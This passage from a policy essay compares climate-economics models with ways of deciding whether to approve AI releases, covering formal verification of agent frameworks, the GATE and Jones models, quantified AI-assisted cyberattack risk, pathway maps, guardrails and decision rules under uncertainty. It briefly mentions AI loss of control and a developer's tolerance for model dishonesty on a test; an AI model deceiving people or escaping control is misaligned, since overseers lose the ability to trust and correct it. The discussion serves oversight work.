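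Hatfield-Dodds remains unconvinced even about physical systems. He calls it "risible" to claim that useful over-approximations are feasible. He has bet one of the paper's contributors $10,000 against $1,000 over a mechanical lock with a formal proof that nobody can pick it. He wins if nobody has produced a verified design and at least three working copies by the end of 2026. If the locks exist, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick one. A lock is about as small and closed as a physical system can be, so an unpicked lock would be weak evidence that anyone can put a bound on a market.

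### Where bounds have worked

Ammann replies that the approach is already useful, or soon will be, in passenger aviation, railways and autonomous vehicles. Dalrymple and colleagues also cite bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory has since brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

People designed all these systems and know the relevant equations within a tested range. The safety requirement usually concerns the system itself, such as keeping two trains off the same stretch of track. Engineers also restrict human behaviour where they can instead of predicting it. A railway can brake a train automatically if the driver passes a red signal, so engineers don't need to model why drivers do this. Caution also has smaller drawbacks in these fields. An engineer who overestimates the load on a bridge uses more steel than necessary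 but still gets a bridge, while a gatekeeper that overestimates the risk of a plan blocks it.

The newest results follow the same pattern. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) gives the first formal proof for an agent framework, the software through which an AI agent acts on other systems. It proves that a small framework called PocketFlow carries out only the actions its policy allows. For a trading agent, such a policy might forbid any order above $1 million. The proof assumes nothing about the AI, which may request any action the framework recognises, in any order.

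This is a stronger guarantee than any forecast of the AI's behaviour could offer, but it covers only effects that pass through the verified software. Moon and Varshney leave flaws in the operating system and hardware to other defences, and they mention a serious Linux flaw that went undiscovered for nearly ten years. Their method also can't check whether the AI is truthful, or whether a permitted order for $900,000 will start a panic.

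Even verified software can have errors in its specification, the statement of what it should do. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) reports three bugs in a verified cryptography library made by the company Cryspen, one in a proof and two in the mathematical specification of an encryption method. Symbolic Software is in a public dispute with Cryspen, so it has a motive to find fault, but the bugs are specific enough for outsiders to check. If specialists can make such errors when specifying an encryption method, a specification of social harm will probably contain more.

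*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) still lists world models with formal guarantees as a research goal, and describes them as "challenging to construct". When ARIA changed course in 2025, Dalrymple had a much narrower first demonstration in mind, a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Such a firewall could help keep intruders out of the grid without any model of how traders behave.

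## Could today's models of AI's effects support an approval?

Judging whether to release a general AI model requires some idea of what people will do with it, whereas a firewall can protect a power grid without any forecast of how people will behave. Economists and AI safety researchers have begun to model AI's effects, but their models of the whole economy mostly leave out the dangers. Other models put numbers on a danger but cover only a narrow part of it.

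### An IAM for automation

The nearest counterpart to DICE for AI is *GATE* (2025), a model from the research group Epoch AI. In the model, a single planner divides the world's output each year among consumption, ordinary capital, computing hardware, and research into better chips and software. Spending on AI raises "effective compute", which counts a better algorithm as if it were extra hardware. With more effective compute, AI can do more of the tasks that people do now. Output rises, and the planner reinvests part of the increase in AI.

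The central equation links computing to automation:

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) log₁₀(C/C₀)/D

Here f is the share of tasks that AI can do, and f₀ is that share at the start. C is the effective compute behind the most capable system, and C₀ is the level at which automation begins to spread. D is the number of tenfold increases in compute between C₀ and full automation.

As an invented example, suppose that AI can do 10% of tasks today and that full automation requires 10³⁶ operations. If D is 8, a system with 10³² operations can do 55% of tasks. If D is 4, the same system can still do only 10%, and AI takes over the other 90% during the next four tenfold increases in operations. GATE's builders acknowledge substantial uncertainty about D and let users choose from a wide range.

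The results also depend on ρ, which measures how easily one task can substitute for another. Suppose AI supplied unlimited labour for a third of all tasks, while the number of people doing each of the others stayed the same. The economy's effective labour would be multiplied by (2/3)^(1/ρ). At the default ρ of −0.65, it would nearly double. Users may choose any value from −5, where effective labour would rise by 8%, to −0.2, where it would rise more than sevenfold. The planner also needs a discount rate and a curvature for utility, two of the most disputed choices in climate economics.

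Epoch AI acknowledges that the model omits several things, including shortages of training data, technical progress outside AI, competition between AI companies, and prices and wages. In the model, displaced workers either move to new tasks at once or never work again. An optional add-on lets the planner be uncertain whether AI will ever do every task, but on the model's true path AI always does eventually. Epoch AI accepts that varying the inputs can't fully make up for such structural limits.

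GATE models computing, automation and output, but not accidents, misuse or loss of control. Users can test a cap on large training runs, but the basic model includes no AI disaster that the cap could prevent, so an official could use it to explore only the economic cost of delaying AI, not any harm the delay might avert.

### Growth against extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, adds the missing danger to a much simpler model. Using AI for T years raises consumption per person from c₀ to c₀eᵍᵀ, and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT). Here g is the growth that AI brings and δ is the yearly risk of extinction (not time preference, as in the Ramsey rule). Society should keep going until

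v(c) = g/δ

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 in the United States today, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and average consumption is around $40,000. The value rises as people get richer, so they become less willing to gamble.

The table assumes that AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction. Curvature is the parameter called φ in DICE. The row for 1.45 comes from applying Jones's formula to GATE's default value.

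| Curvature of utility | Years of AI growth | Rise in consumption | Accepted chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 1.45 | 8.8 | 2.4-fold | 8% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6-fold | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3-fold | 2% |

When the curvature is above 1, utility has a ceiling, so even infinite consumption would add only a limited amount of well-being. At exactly 1 there is no ceiling, and a large enough gain can justify a one-in-three chance of extinction.

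The answer is just as sensitive to the risk. If δ is 2%, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so society should stop at once whichever curvature in the table is right. The answer changes at a yearly risk of about 1.7%. Jones calls the 1% and 2% figures "completely made up", and no available evidence could show whether the true risk is above or below 1.7%.

Medical progress can change the result again. Jones told the Stanford research institute SIEPR that if AI halved death rates, the acceptable risk of extinction would rise from 4% to 25% or more. Extra wealth matters less as people get richer, but extra years of life don't lose their value in the same way.

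Better data on saving and investment wouldn't settle the curvature either. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) warns that models of this kind use one parameter both for how people spread consumption over time and for how much existential risk humanity should accept. It adds that the few people who decide whether to deploy such AI may be unusually willing to take risks. Jones built his model to show what someone must believe to favour going ahead, and it is useful for that, but it can't show whether those beliefs are true.

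### AI inside DICE

*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* adds an AI sector to DICE-2023. In the model, AI uses a lot of energy and speeds up growth, but it also helps other industries cut emissions and helps people adapt to warming. The study compares two futures, one in which AI affects growth about as much as earlier computing did and one in which it brings a new industrial revolution.

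With weak climate policy, AI adds 0.1 °C to warming by 2100 in the modest scenario and 0.8 °C in the revolutionary one. The climate costs cancel about a fifth of AI's economic gains in the modest scenario and about a quarter in the revolutionary one. An optimal carbon tax would reduce those shares to about 4% and 1%, respectively.

The choice of future can even determine whether AI raises or lowers the SCC. With weak climate policy, the SCC in 2050 is $166 a tonne without AI. It falls to $126 in the modest future, where better adaptation outweighs the extra emissions, and rises to $425 in the revolutionary one. The study's 2,000 simulations varied only three inputs, which concern AI's emissions and its help with adaptation, so the resulting ranges leave out the uncertainty about growth. Warming in the revolutionary future also reaches 4.2 °C, a level at which Barrage and Nordhaus advise against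 relying on their damage function.

The finding that AI raises emissions is more robust, because it holds in both futures. To reverse it, AI would have to cut the carbon intensity of the world economy by about 28% in the modest future and 90% in the revolutionary one. This is useful to a government planning its climate policy, but it is little help in deciding whether to release a particular AI model, because the study treats AI as a stock of capital and counts only harm from climate change.

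### Mapping the routes to harm

Other researchers start from a danger and trace how it could come about. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, maps routes to six kinds of catastrophe, including cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and sudden or gradual loss of control. Each route runs from a hazard through an event to its consequences. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant skills, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass injury and death.

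The maps deliberately omit probabilities, so they can show where a safeguard might break the chain but not how likely the chain is. Chin also distinguishes harms that follow a direct path from those that arise through feedback between many parts of a system. Traditional risk methods suit the direct kind better, so they may be less suited to markets.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) goes further and estimates the likelihood and severity of harm along each route, as nuclear engineers do. It notes that an assessment of AI must cover effects on society as well as technical failures. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report from September, analysts using this method examine what a system can do, what it knows, what it has access to and which areas of life it could affect. They then combine their estimates in a report card.

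The workshop report notes that the classical method assumes analysts can identify most failures in advance. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) explains that nuclear regulators therefore also require plants to withstand a fixed set of accidents, whatever their estimated probability.

### From a test score to a sum of money

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) carries the calculation from an AI's test scores through to expected harm in dollars. It builds nine models of cyberattacks, one of which covers criminal gangs of about ten people who break into medium-sized companies through flaws in internet-facing software, steal data, encrypt files and demand a ransom.

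The expected yearly harm is the number of gangs, times the attacks each gang attempts, times the chance of success, times the cost of a successful attack. The table gives the most likely values.

| Factor | Without AI | With the AI of October 2025 | Where the figure without AI comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | Reported shares and assumptions, multiplied together |
| Attacks per gang per year | 200 | 215 | A judgement based on rough estimates of 150, 350 and 400 |
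| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11% | Nine estimated probabilities, multiplied together |
| Cost per successful attack | $0.8 million | $0.9 million | Mainly surveys of victims |
| Yearly harm | $102 million | About $260 million | The four factors multiplied |

(Murray and colleagues calculate the $102 million this way. The 11% and the $260 million come from multiplying their most likely values for AI in the same way.)

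Even the figures without AI involve much guesswork. Murray and colleagues began their count of gangs with about 700 criminal groups and individuals who use rented ransomware, a number based partly on a report that one ransomware service had 193 such customers and partly on assumptions about the other services. They assumed that about a third were gangs of the right kind and that 40% of those attacked companies of the right size. They then applied published figures for the share that both steal and encrypt data (40%) and the share that get in through software flaws (29%). This gave an estimate of about ten gangs, with a plausible range from 1 to 40.

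The AI column starts from two benchmark scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and an OpenAI coding agent solved 12.5% of those in BountyBench, which uses real software flaws. The team converted each score into the hardest task that an AI at that level could solve. No data exist on how an AI with that ability would change each factor. The table's estimates of those changes come from a language model that answered as five imaginary cybersecurity experts.

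The full simulation draws every factor at random within its range. Its most likely total with AI is $103 million, and 90% of the results lie between $8.8 million and $1.75 billion. (The $103 million can't be compared with the $102 million in the table. When distributions are lopsided, multiplying the most likely values doesn't give the most likely total.)

Nine human experts also estimated the factors for this scenario. Their estimates of how much AI would increase the harm were much higher than those of the imaginary experts, in some cases more than ten times as high. In two of the other eight scenarios, the simulation suggested that the AI of 2025 would reduce the harm. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the language model's narrow ranges, which cut off the highest losses and so lowered the average.

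The model also omits improvements in defence and new kinds of attack. Murray and colleagues suspect that the cost of an attack has a fat tail, which their method may not capture. They advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers for now.

The model has two further problems as a basis for a release decision. It compares a world with AI to one without it, but a regulator needs to know how much a new system adds when criminals already have others. Its scale also ends with an AI that can solve the hardest tasks chosen from the two tests, so a system well beyond that point, as OpenAI's Astra may be, would get the same estimate as one that had only just reached it.

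### What release approvals rest on in late 2026

Developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, like the one for cybersecurity that Astra crossed in September. Murray and colleagues object that these thresholds don't measure the risk itself, so nobody can tell how much the resulting safeguards reduce that risk or whether they are enough. A forecast of consequences matters only when a developer decides where to set the threshold.

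OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, introduces safety cases and requires a review before an AI model moves from research to staff use, and again before release. A safety case could include a consequence model. It could also rest on the argument that the AI lacks a dangerous ability or that the safeguards will hold, neither of which requires a forecast of the harm.

In the United States, a June 2026 executive order set up voluntary government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Conner argues that this amounts to licensing, partly because the Commerce Department used export controls that month to make Anthropic withdraw two models for almost three weeks. The testing framework is still unpublished, so outsiders can't check whether officials forecast consequences.

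The three bills that Hashim, Irwin and Ford compare would all set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous AI models. A consequence model could help officials judge the danger, but they could also decide without one.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to calling for a consequence model. It calls for risk modelling, which it defines (as quoted by Chin) as "a structured process aimed at specifying pathways" by which a serious risk could become real. A developer could meet that definition with a diagram like Chin's, without estimating any probabilities.

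### Decisions the models can and can't inform

The cyber models are already good enough to help defenders compare some options. Because the factors multiply, a measure that halves the chance of breaking in also halves the expected harm, whether there are five gangs or fifty. The comparison holds even if the estimated total is far off, as long as the gangs don't switch to another method. Test designers can also use the models to find where better evidence would narrow the estimates most.

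A regulator can use pathway maps to set conditions for a release, for example by identifying a step where a safeguard would block several routes to harm. Governments can use GATE and the climate study to prepare for a range of futures, provided they treat the growth scenarios as assumptions.

None of these models can show that a release meets a numerical limit on harm. If a regulator limited the cost of AI-assisted attacks of the kind in the table to $500 million a year, it couldn't tell whether even the AI of 2025 complied, because the 90% range runs from far below that limit to more than three times the limit. The estimate also covers only one type of attack on one type of company, whereas a general AI model can do harm in many other ways.

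The models are even less useful to a gatekeeper judging individual actions. To judge the power-market rule, it would need to predict how a change in payments affects bids, investment and the risk of blackouts. GATE has no prices, Jones's model has no markets, and the cyber models cover only attacks.

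## What can decide an approval when no model is trusted?

Officials have to approve or refuse AI systems whether or not they trust a model, just as governments have to set climate policy. Critics and some users of climate models have proposed decision methods that need less modelling or use models for something other than prediction.

### A sum short enough to check

Pindyck would replace the IAM by asking experts how likely a few very large losses of output are if emissions continue as usual, and how far the world would have to cut emissions to avoid them. Dividing the present value of the avoided losses by the tonnes cut gives the SCC. It doesn't matter whether a loss comes from extreme warming or from moderate warming that does unexpected damage.

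His example has three possible losses in 50 years' time: 10% of output with a probability of 0.2, 30% with a probability of 0.1, and 50% with a probability of 0.05. The expected loss is 2% + 3% + 2.5%, or 7.5%. To calculate an SCC from this using invented numbers, suppose that world output is $100 trillion and grows by 2% a year, that any loss lasts from year 50 to year 100, and that avoiding it means cutting emissions by 30 billion tonnes a year for 50 years. At a discount rate of 4%, the avoided losses are worth about $90 trillion today, and the SCC is about $60 a tonne. At 3%, the SCC is about $120, so the choice of discount rate matters as much as it did in the IAMs.

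The table shows what happens at the 4% rate if experts disagree tenfold about the probabilities.

| Chance of losing 50% | Chances of the smaller losses | Expected loss | SCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | As in the example | 5.25% | $42 |
| 5% | As in the example | 7.5% | $60 |
| 50% | As in the example | 30% | $240 |
| 0.5% | A tenth of the example | 0.75% | $6 |

A measure that costs $30 a tonne is worthwhile in the first three rows, so experts who disagree only about the worst outcome could agree to adopt it. An expert who thinks all three losses are ten times less likely would reject it. A measure that costs $100 a tonne is worthwhile only in the third row.

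Pindyck (2018), in *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited*, tried the method on experts. He emailed 6,833 researchers with highly cited work related to climate change, and about 1,000 replied, though many of the replies were unusable. Individual experts' answers implied SCCs from near zero to about $1,800 a tonne, with a mean of $291 and about a third below $100. Pindyck applied the same 3% discount rate to everyone, so most of the spread came from the probabilities they gave. He concluded that he couldn't offer a single SCC or even a narrow range.

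In 2015 he had expected experts to agree on such questions fairly easily, but the survey is good evidence that they don't. He still learned from it that most of the experts' beliefs implied an SCC well above the official figure of about $40. Pooling only the answers of those who felt confident about their probabilities gave $108 to $138, roughly half the figure for all respondents. But confident experts aren't necessarily more accurate, so a regulator who listened only to them would roughly halve the estimate without any new evidence about the climate.

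The method also relies on a model more than it seems to. Pindyck had to fit a curve to the experts' probabilities, and the same pooled answers gave $209 with a thin-tailed curve and $295 with a fat-tailed one. The experts also needed some idea of how emissions cause a large loss to say how far emissions must fall to prevent it. The written model is much smaller, but part of the old one has been replaced by the experts' unwritten assumptions, which outsiders can't inspect.

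A regulator might ask a panel of experts for the chance of a few specified disasters within two years, with and without an AI release. If the answers were 1.1% and 1.0%, the decision would depend on a difference of 0.1 percentage points between two guesses, each of which could be wrong by a factor of ten. The panel would do better to estimate the added risk directly and publish its reasons. The developer could supply test results but shouldn't choose the experts.

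### Setting the limit first

The UK government (2009) stopped using the SCC to appraise its policies. Since then it has valued a tonne of carbon dioxide at the cost of the most expensive cut needed to meet its emissions targets. The UK government's *Valuation of greenhouse gas emissions* (2021) explains that this approach relies less on uncertain estimates of damage.

To set the current values, officials looked up the carbon prices in published scenarios that meet a target of 1.5 °C of warming. The median price for 2040 was £326 a tonne. Officials assumed that the value rises by 1.5% a year and put a range of 50% either side of it. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *Carbon valuation* (2025) gives a value of £273 a tonne for 2025, rising to £398 by 2050. One recent change to a scheme that helps poorer households with energy bills carried £70 million in carbon costs. Applying the 50% range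 would give £35 million to £105 million.

This calculation uses no damage function, but IAMs produced the carbon prices in those scenarios. The government's model of a global carbon market gave £576 for 2040, above the £489 at the top of the official range. The value measures the cost of meeting a target, not the harm a tonne of emissions does. A cheap new way to remove carbon from the air would lower the value, even though each tonne emitted would do as much damage as before.

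Stern, Stiglitz and Taylor (2021), in *The Economics of Immense Risk, Urgent Action and Radical Change*, defend a similar order of decision, which they call the guardrail approach. Governments first rule out any path with an unacceptable risk of catastrophe and then choose the best of the rest. Drink-driving laws work this way, with a fixed limit on blood alcohol. They argue that more than 190 countries could accept the Paris climate agreement without first agreeing on a damage function or a discount rate. The countries needed only good evidence that a very bad outcome was likely enough to matter and could be avoided at moderate cost.

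This is an advantage over a cost-benefit calculation, but the approach still needs evidence. Stern and colleagues concede that adding a temperature limit to an IAM can't show what the limit should be. Nordhaus disputes that the cost is moderate, because in DICE a limit of 1.5 °C is essentially out of reach. *Carbon pricing under uncertainty* (2021) adds that even after governments agree on a temperature, the matching emissions cap depends on how sensitive the climate is and how much risk they will tolerate. The Roosevelt Institute (2022), an American think tank, suggested using target-based values as a benchmark for IAM estimates, which makes sense because the two methods fail for partly different reasons.

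In AI, the counterpart is a fixed limit that a developer must meet before release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's criteria, which require its system to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. These limits are easy to check but, like capability thresholds, they don't measure harm. If each restricted question had an independent one-in-20 chance of being answered, someone who asked 20 of them would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. The developer's framework also allows for cases where the expected benefits outweigh the risks a test reveals, so the limits are not really fixed.

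Connecting a test score to harm requires a model like the one Murray and colleagues built for cyberattacks. A regulator can use a smaller model if it limits something easier to measure. For the power-market rule, it could require the grid to keep at least five gigawatts of spare capacity at all times, instead of limiting the chance of a blackout. Engineers would still need a model to determine whether five gigawatts is enough, but it would be mostly physics.

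### Searching for the conditions under which a plan fails

Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, recommends robust decision making, which uses models to find a plan's weaknesses. Analysts run a proposed plan through thousands of possible futures. They look for the combination of conditions that separates the failures from the successes, change the plan to cope with those conditions, and test it again. They prefer a plan that does reasonably well in most futures to one that does best in the most likely future.

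An early study compared a carbon tax, subsidies for clean technology, both together, and neither. It used a model with 30 uncertain inputs to build 1,611 futures. All of them matched the economic record from 1950 to 2000, but their emissions differed by up to a factor of ten by the middle of this century. The tax alone did best if new technology spread easily and climate damage was low. The combination did best in most other conditions, and whenever another policy beat it, the margin was small. A computer search for futures that would overturn this finding found none. A government could therefore choose the combination without deciding which forecast to believe.

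For the power-market rule, the analysts might find that nearly all blackouts happen when more than three gas plants close before a cold winter. The government could then make owners give two years' notice of a closure and restore the old payments if more than two give notice. Everyone would know which warning sign to watch, so monitoring would work better than it would for a general worry about blackouts. An AI developer could likewise begin with a limited group of customers and widen access only if reports of misuse stayed low. This wouldn't work for a developer that publishes its model for anyone to download, because the developer couldn't withdraw access.

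Robust decision making takes more computing than a single forecast. Its model has to include the futures that matter, such as one in which traders collude, but it doesn't have to predict which future will happen. Counting failures can mislead, because the share of runs that fail is not a real-world probability, and a developer could lower it by adding mild futures. The regulator, rather than the developer, should therefore define failure, and outsiders should be allowed to run the model to look for failures the developer missed. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that robust decision making is still largely untested for frontier AI.

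### Three rules, three answers

Suppose a regulator has three models of what a new AI system will do, and no good reason to trust one more than another. In the first, the system mostly helps people defend their computers. In the second, criminals misuse it somewhat, and in the third they misuse it a great deal. The table gives invented net benefits in billions of dollars.

| Decision | Mostly helpful | Some misuse | Serious misuse | Average | Worst result | Greatest regret |
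|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | 100 | 40 | −60 | 27 | −60 | 60 |
| Release to vetted users | 50 | 20 | −20 | 17 | −20 | 50 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Regret is the gap between the result of a decision and the best result available under the same model. For example, if the regulator holds the system back and the first model is right, the regret is $100 billion.

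Three regulators with the same models and numbers reach different decisions. The one who goes by the average, or expected value, releases the system to everyone. The one who wants the best worst case holds it back, and the one who wants the least regret releases it to vetted users.

The expected-value ranking depends on the models' weights. If the first two models split the remaining weight equally, full release ranks first until the third model's weight passes about 47%, and holding back ranks first once that weight passes about 64%. The other two rules need no weights, which is their main advantage when nobody can justify a probability.

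However, the list of models can matter more than the rule. If the developer persuades the regulator to drop the third model, full release ranks first under all three rules. If a critic adds a fourth model in which full release costs $1 trillion and limited release costs $300 billion, holding back ranks first under all three, provided the expected-value rule still weights the models equally. The least-regret rule also depends on which options are listed. If the developer proposes a release without safeguards, worth $170 billion, $30 billion and −$300 billion under the original three models, that option doesn't rank first under any rule. But adding it raises the regret of the cautious options so much that full release now has the least regret. A regulator using this rule therefore has to control the list of options as well as the list of models.

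The zeros in the last row are also too simple, because holding back can itself do harm. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) sets out the possible errors for a proposed treaty to halt progress towards superintelligent AI. Wrongly refusing the treaty could lead to human extinction, while governments that wrongly sign it lose the benefits of more advanced AI and may fall behind countries that ignore it. As long as no model predicts extinction after signing, the worst-case and least-regret rules both favour the treaty, however implausible the model that predicts extinction without it. Nordhaus's objection about spending trillions on an almost impossible asteroid applies too. Someone has to decide which models are plausible enough to include, and that judgement is much like assigning a probability.

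### Who checks the assumptions?

Each of these procedures leaves assumptions for someone to check. Modellers often do this with sensitivity analysis, varying the inputs and recording how the answer changes. Varying them one at a time is not enough, because a plan may still work despite an error in any one of ten inputs but fail when two are wrong together. With ten inputs, there are 45 pairs to check.

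In 2013 Andrea Saltelli and colleagues proposed a broader check called sensitivity auditing. The auditor looks for unstated assumptions and for uncertain inputs that the modeller has narrowed to get a definite answer. The auditor also asks whether the model addresses the right question and whose interests it serves. *Climate Models as Economic Guides*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, similarly argues that nobody should present economic estimates based on climate models as "facts" in support of a policy. It adds that more complex models may show that today's uncertainty estimates are too small.

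An auditor of an AI developer's risk model would need its code, as well as any versions the developer built but didn't submit, to check whether the developer had picked the most favourable one. An audit alone can't approve or refuse anything, though, and a determined critic can attack assumptions in any model, as the White House did with the social cost of carbon in 2025. The regulator should therefore decide beforehand what happens when an assumption fails the audit. For instance, a cautious value could replace it.

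### When should the assumptions change?

EPA built its 2023 estimate from separate modules, following a 2017 recommendation from the US National Academies, which advise the government on science. Specialists can replace one module without rebuilding the others. The Academies also recommended updating the estimate about every five years, with public comment and outside scientific review.

Replacing a module is easy only if a better one is ready. For example, after *Nature* retracted the Kotz paper, the central banks' network put no other damage function in its place. An AI regulator could avoid such a gap by keeping a second, more cautious version of each important module. It would also have to test the modules together, because much of the danger in a case like the power-market rule comes from the links between them.

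The UK government also reviews its carbon values every five years, or sooner in exceptional circumstances. It doesn't review them more often because frequent changes would hold different policies to different standards. A five-year cycle is sensible for carbon but far too long for AI, where developers release new models every few months. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) calls for regulation that responds quickly to changing conditions, and for regulators with the resources to act early.

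A regulator could combine speed with stability by reopening a module only after certain events: a serious accident, a failed forecast, or a new system scoring beyond the top of the module's scale. The values would stay fixed between such events, so a developer couldn't have them changed in the middle of an application. Someone independent of both the developer and the current government should decide when an event has occurred. Otherwise, a change of president could by itself change the values, as happened with the SCC.
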